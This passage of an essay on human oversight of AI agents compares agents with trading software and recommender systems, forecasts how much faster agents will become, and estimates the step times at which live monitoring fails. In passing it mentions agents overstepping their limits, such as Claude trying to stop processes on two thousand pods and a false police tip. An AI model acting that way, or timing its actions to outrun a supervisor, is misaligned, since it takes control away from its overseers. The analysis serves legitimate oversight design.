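Other exchanges are similarly fast. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) summarises a study of 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange in 2015. When several firms raced to act on the same out-of-date price, the winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by 5 to 10 microseconds. There were about 71,000 of these races a day, and they accounted for a fifth of trading volume. Maciejewski's *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that price updates in Chicago arrive about 7.5 microseconds apart in busy moments, and that one trading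 system processes an update in about 1 microsecond.

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that the most common gap between events on an exchange is about 29 microseconds. Roughly a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it, so even machines can't always respond to one event before the next occurs.

People can't approve or stop individual orders at this pace, but an accident usually involves many orders and may last long enough for people to intervene.

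### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of their summary.

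At 2:32 pm, a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the trading volume and led the program to sell faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell by 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and a supervisor who needed 14 seconds to respond would have had one second left.

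At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is about as long as a typical step of a coding agent, and too short for most people to work out what is happening. The pause could still help because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another.

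Human review worked less well in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could consider whether the price data was wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew. Some traded by hand, but only in some securities, because they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few firms left to trade with, some orders went through at one cent a share and others at $100,000.

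Each firm had sensible reasons to stop trading, but so many stopping at once hurt the market. By about 3:00 pm, after people had checked their data and systems, most prices were back to normal. Human judgement helped the market recover but was far too slow to prevent the fall.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed records that identified the account behind each futures trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available offers to buy before slower traders could. They recommend wider use of short automatic trading pauses. Their findings support the regulators' account but are not independent of it, since the regulators relied partly on an early version of the paper.

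### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, the setting that should have activated the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after completing the customer's request. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

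That is an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. A person who spent 550 milliseconds on each would have needed more than 25 days without a break. But the accident lasted long enough for people to have limited the losses. If the losses grew evenly, they came to about $10 million a minute, and shutting down the router after five minutes would have avoided almost 90% of them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, so people had to spot every problem themselves. It also didn't show each account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

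Knight also had an earlier opportunity to find the fault. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old function. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and the SEC found that staff "generally did not review them". Even someone who read one might have been reassured that an unused function was disabled. Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

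One attempted repair made the accident worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and customer orders then activated the old function on those servers too. Anyone under time pressure could easily have made the same choice, because the fault appeared on the day the update was released. The router kept sending millions of orders while staff looked for the cause.

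Knight's staff failed the intervention test because, although they noticed the problem quickly, they took too long to understand it and decide what to do. They didn't need to find the faulty code to know that the router should stop. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, staff had to weigh the growing positions against the consequences of shutting down a router that handled about 1% of all US share trading. Summer Yue, by contrast, had decided to stop the agent in her inbox but couldn't do so from her phone.

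### Limits checked before each order

Software could also have stopped Knight's router without diagnosing the fault. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions built up, but nothing enforced it. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, with a loss of less than $200,000.

US rules already required something like this. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Most of the rule had been in effect for over a year when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

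A limit also has to be low enough to stop harmful orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading. According to Bloomberg, two stocks fell 99% during the disruptions, and Google's share price fell almost 3% in less than a second.

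Limits that a person can dismiss have the same weakness as an approval prompt. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators. The order triggered 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The Bank of England found that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, which stopped parts of the order. The trader could override the rest without reading them. No hard block applied to the order's total value, although a single cap on that value could have rejected the whole order.

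Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the trader's sell order and passed the remaining $189 billion to a trading algorithm. Because the algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, it had sold only about $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received, by the time the trader cancelled the order. These sales still caused a five-minute selloff in Stockholm and, at one point, wiped €300 billion off European share values, as Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) reports.

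The Citigroup case supports using both automatic limits and human intervention. Software stopped more than half of the order immediately, and the rest executed slowly enough for a person to cancel nearly all of it.

### Trading halts and kill switches

The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging evidence for trading halts, but it is one case, and prices might have recovered without it. The United States also had market-wide halts, but the fall on 6 May wasn't large enough to trigger them. Regulators then introduced a five-minute halt for any covered stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. A fall of 3% in less than a second, such as Google's, wouldn't trigger such a halt.

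Halts can also fail to keep prices sensible. They give people time to think, but they don't ensure that buyers will return. Encyclopedia.pub's article on the flash crash describes the rules introduced after 2010 as inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

A firm's own kill switch works best when it triggers automatically. Knight already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their profits or losses passed a limit. The order router had no equivalent, so its shutdown depended on staff who were still looking for the fault.

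### Recommender systems

Recommender systems can be much slower than trading software and still make far too many choices for people to check. When Twitter published part of its recommendation code in 2023, it said the system took under 1.5 seconds on average to put together a user's feed. A person can make a simple choice about as quickly, but the system put together about 5 billion feeds a day, or 58,000 a second. If reviewers spent 8 seconds on each feed, Twitter would have needed over 460,000 of them working at any moment.

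Reviewing every feed a recommender system produces wouldn't reveal much. A single bad recommendation usually matters little, and the harm may be visible only across many users. For example, a system might show everyone slightly more of whatever makes them angry, which would be hard to see in one person's feed. People therefore supervise recommender systems mainly by choosing what the systems should aim for and what they must exclude, testing changes on some users, and examining the results.

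These decisions can take days or weeks, so the system's response time hardly matters. The greater risk is that people measure the wrong results, or notice a problem long after it began, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

### How the argument moves to agents

People use these cases to argue about agents. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), for example, Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, writes that a fraud detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour and that a recommendation engine may influence billions of interactions a day. He then turns to agents, which connect tools and models without waiting for a person, and concludes that people can't supervise AI "at machine speed and scale".

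The article gives no sources for these volumes and no comparable figure for agents. It says an agent's workflow may have tens or hundreds of steps, too many for a person to interpret easily. That may be true, but a workflow can be hard to understand without being fast, and this one could take hours.

A single coding agent also handles far less volume than a fraud model. At the average rate in the *TraceLab* logs, an agent performs about 157 actions an hour, so it would take about 6,400 agents to perform a million an hour. A large company could still reach that total. Anthropic's interactive agents, which by the earlier estimate are equivalent to about 7,600 running day and night, would perform about 1.2 million actions an hour if they all worked at that rate. The comparison with fraud models is therefore reasonable for a company's whole fleet, but misleading for a person watching one agent.

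Kazim also cites flash crashes as evidence that failures spread "before humans even realize something went wrong", and argues that human review can at best explain the damage afterwards. The regulators' records only partly support this. Knight's staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, and the Citigroup trader cancelled an order before the algorithm had sold 1% of it. In both cases, a firm-wide limit would have worked better than a person, which supports Kazim's proposal that people set thresholds and software enforce them.

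### Testing the analogy

| | Trading software | Recommender systems | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision or step | About 3 to 30 microseconds | Around a second | Often 5 to 9 seconds |
| Variety of actions | Place, change or cancel an order | Choose and rank items | Anything the agent's tools allow |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel some trades | The next choice can be different, but users have already seen the last one | Most actions, though about 0.8% appear irreversible |
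| Simple numerical limits | Price, order size and total position | Some, such as how often an advert appears | Spending, deletions and messages, but not whether an action makes sense |

The analogy with trading is weakest on step time. If each event triggers the next, a chain of 1,000 events takes about 0.03 seconds at 29 microseconds each, but 83 minutes at 5 seconds each. Agents that react to one another could cause something like a flash crash, but it would probably unfold slowly enough for a person to stop it if someone was monitoring the whole group. However, an agent can also write and start a program that acts much faster than the agent does, and comparing that program with trading software is fair.

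Agents' actions are harder to check than trading orders because they vary more. An order consists of a few standard facts, such as what to trade, how much and at what price, so simple software can quickly compare it with a limit. Shell commands are rarely that simple. But agents act more slowly, which leaves more time for checks. A one-second check is too slow for high-frequency trading but lengthens a 5-second agent step by only a fifth.

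Trades made at machine speed can only sometimes be reversed. After the flash crash, according to the SEC, the exchanges agreed on a common standard as the markets closed and cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier ones. Trades at prices just under 60% away were not cancelled. Knight lost over $460 million on its unwanted positions. A larger share of an agent's actions than of trades may be easy to undo, but no central authority can cancel everything an agent does.

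Numerical limits are the easiest part of trading supervision for companies to copy. A company can cap how much an agent spends, how many records it deletes or how many messages it sends before it needs approval. As in Merrill's case, the cap has to be close to normal use. An agent that usually deletes three files a day doesn't need a limit of 5,000. A cap of 50 on how many processes an agent can stop at once would have blocked Claude's attempt to stop those on two thousand pods. No reasonable cap would have blocked the false police tip, because it was a single form.

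## How much faster agents could become

Comparing agents to trading software works poorly mainly because agents are still slow, at around 5 to 9 seconds a step. Engineers can speed them up by making the model write faster, having it take fewer steps, or letting it work on programs directly instead of through a screen. Only the first method shortens each step, while the other two shorten the whole task, often by removing steps that a supervisor could have watched.

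### What makes agents faster

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) from memory, along with stored data about the text so far. Reading usually takes longer than the calculation, so memory speed limits how fast the model writes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, lists memory speeds of 3.6 terabytes a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 8 for the newer B200. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, reads 21,000 terabytes a second. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the B200's memory, so a company has to spread a large model over many of these chips.

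OpenAI began offering a coding model on these chips in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the model writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. That is about 21 times the typical speed of Claude Code in the *TraceLab* logs. OpenAI also halved the wait for the first token and cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%. An agent makes such an exchange at every step, so these delays take up a larger share of its time as the model gets faster.

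Codex-Spark was fast partly because it was small. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that Codex-Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 77.3% for the larger GPT-5.3-Codex. Six months later, OpenAI's Ultrafast mode offered up to 750 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, so customers may have to give up less ability to get speed in future.

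Models can also produce several tokens at once. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass through its weights. If three drafted tokens are right, the large model produces at least three tokens in little more time than it needs for one. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 uses a related technique, multi-token prediction, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. These methods save the most time on predictable text, such as routine code.

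Giving agents direct access to programs can save more time than using faster chips. Suppose an agent fills in a form with 20 fields, using one click and one round of typing for each. At 8.5 seconds a step, those 40 steps take nearly six minutes. If the website accepts requests from software, the agent can send all 20 values in one step.

### What keeps agents slow

Faster chips don't shorten a step if the model uses the extra speed to reason for longer. A model that writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 3 seconds, and so does one that writes 3,000 tokens at 1,000 a second. Developers often accept this because longer reasoning tends to give better results on hard tasks.

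A faster model doesn't speed up the tools, websites and people an agent works with. Compiling a program still takes just as long, and Anthropic's agents reportedly spent 80% of session time waiting for staff.

Running agents faster also costs more per token. A chip that serves many users at once reads the model's weights once for all of them, which lowers the cost per user but makes each user wait longer. The *Compute Forecast* gives an example of 1,000 hypothetical chips from 2027 running a very large model. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by about 93%. A company with plenty of work to divide up would therefore get far more done with many slow agents than with a few fast ones.

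### How much time a faster model saves

If the model takes up a share p of a task's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part of the task that doesn't get faster sets a ceiling, which the last column shows.

| Share of time that gets faster | Speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that part is instant |
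|---|---|---|
| 97%, as with GTA1's model calls on the desktop | 7.9 | 33 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 40%, as with the models in the *TraceLab* logs | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20%, if agents spend the other 80% waiting for people | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The overall speedup in the third row understates how much harder the agent would be to supervise. With a model ten times as fast, the job would finish only 1.6 times sooner, but a typical step would shrink from 5 seconds to about 0.6. Most of the tool time came from a few very long calls, so a typical step is nearly all model time. A developer would still sit through the same long builds, but between them the agent could take ten actions in six seconds.

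### Forecasts and measured speeds

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a future "powerful AI" that absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he expected the physical world and other software to slow it down at times. According to a footnote, models already worked at about this speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. Their speed had stayed roughly constant because better chips had offset the slowdown from larger models.

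If a page is 500 words, writing one in 20 seconds comes to about 33 tokens a second. Standard services have sped up only modestly since then:

| Period | System | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Typical models | about 33 tokens/s | Amodei, assuming a 500-word page |
| 2025 | Agent S2, one desktop task | about 48 s a step | *OSWorld-Human* |
| February 2026 | Codex-Spark | over 1,000 tokens/s | OpenAI |
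| 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, desktop | 8.2–8.8 s a step | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| 2026 | Claude Code and Codex, everyday use | 34–47 tokens/s | Zhu and colleagues |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 tokens/s | OpenAI |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 45–69 tokens/s | Artificial Analysis |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so they don't give a precise rate of progress. Desktop agents have clearly become faster, partly because developers dropped designs that called several models at every step. Leading models in standard service now write perhaps twice as fast as they did, and the fastest option is now much faster than standard service.

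*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research at a fictional company. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a better model that thinks about 50 times as fast as people. The scenario assumes people think at 10 words a second, about two and a half times Brysbaert's average reading speed. At that average, each copy would think about 126 times as fast as a supervisor could read its thoughts.

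In the scenario, the first large group of AI coders makes the company's research only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and extra programming brings diminishing returns. Even so, people need several days to check what the AI does in one, and the company has an older model do most of the monitoring. If "several" means three, a reviewer who starts on the first day will still have 20 days of the AI's work to check after a 30-day month.

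The *Compute Forecast* assumes that the copies average 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 430 by the end of the year. In late 2026, standard service runs at between a fifth and a third of the early-2027 speed, fast modes reach an estimated 140 to 170 tokens a second, and Ultrafast exceeds both forecast speeds. The technology for such speeds therefore exists, but most agents don't use it. A company's internal agents might be faster than the ones it sells.

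The scenario's predictions about AI progress more broadly have been somewhat too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own team, found that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. A later, independent count, *AI 2027 tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved a median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. Amodei's essay suggested that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it might be one to two years away. These dates are mostly about AI's capabilities, which could improve greatly without each step taking less time.

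### Why numbers may grow faster than speed

The cost of running AI has changed far more than its speed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

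At that rate, a company that runs ten agents could run 130 equally capable ones for the same money a year later. At 5 seconds a step, its agents would together go from 120 actions a minute to 1,560 without any agent getting faster. The company could spend the savings on speed instead, but the *Compute Forecast* example shows how much output it could lose by doing so.

The number of agents a fixed budget can run will probably grow less than 13-fold a year, because many companies will spend the savings on a better model. The cost of answering test questions is also an imperfect guide to the cost of agents' work, which includes retries and checks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3 to 1,000 times depending on the task and the level of performance. Even a fivefold fall would let the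 budget for ten agents pay for 50, too many for one person to follow closely.

Budgets can also grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. The world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for raw computing power, because newer chips also have better memory and faster links between them.

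*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of top-tier agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If each supervisor could follow 2.5 agents, the number for agents that need a brief check after each 45-second turn, watching them all would take 56 to 280 million full-time supervisors. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

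This is an estimate of capacity, and nobody knows whether there will be enough useful work for so many agents. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI argues that a compute shortage is likely soon, especially for the long inputs that agents need, and expects it to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models. That would slow growth in the number of top-tier agents, but not necessarily in the total number of agents.

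### The step time at which live monitoring fails

There is no single step time at which a person becomes too slow, because the intervention window also depends on how many steps separate the first visible sign from the harm. If the agent takes one action per step, the supervisor is in time only when

step time > supervisor's response time ÷ steps until the harm

For the supervisor who needs 14 seconds, the limit is 14 seconds per action if the next action does the damage, 4.7 seconds if the third does, and 1.4 seconds if the tenth does. The middle case matches the earlier example of an agent that opens a file of passwords and posts them three actions later.

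The table applies the 4.7-second limit to current products. The last three step times are estimates. The estimate for the fast modes divides the model time in a typical *TraceLab* step by 2.5. The other two add an assumed half-second wait for the first token to the time the model would take to write the typical 214 tokens at its advertised speed.

| Agent | Typical step time | Further actions in 14 seconds | In time to stop the third action? |
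|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, desktop | 8.2–8.8 s | 1 | Yes |
| Claude Code and Codex, everyday use | about 5 s | 2 | Barely |
| Coding agent in a fast mode | about 2 s | 6 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | about 0.9 s | 15 | No |
| Codex-Spark | about 0.8 s | 17 | No |

By this measure, some coding agents already on sale are too fast for live monitoring, and ordinary ones are close to the limit. About half of an ordinary agent's steps are faster than its typical step, so the supervisor will sometimes be too late with those agents too. Desktop agents are slow enough to monitor live, but only when they don't batch actions or run scripts.

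A supervisor who knows exactly what to look for can take less than 14 seconds, but even choosing between two buttons takes people about 550 milliseconds. If an agent acts every half-second and its next action will do damage, nobody can reliably stop it in time.

At 0.8 seconds a step, a Codex-Spark turn of 11 actions, about the average in *TraceLab*, would end after roughly 9 seconds unless a slow tool delayed it. OpenAI advertises that users can interrupt and redirect Codex-Spark as it works, but the edits will be finished before most users could stop them. That is reasonable when the agent works on a copy of a project, and by default Codex-Spark makes only small edits and doesn't run tests unless asked. If the agent can deploy software or delete records, the product has to halt it before those actions, because the person watching won't be able to stop it in time.
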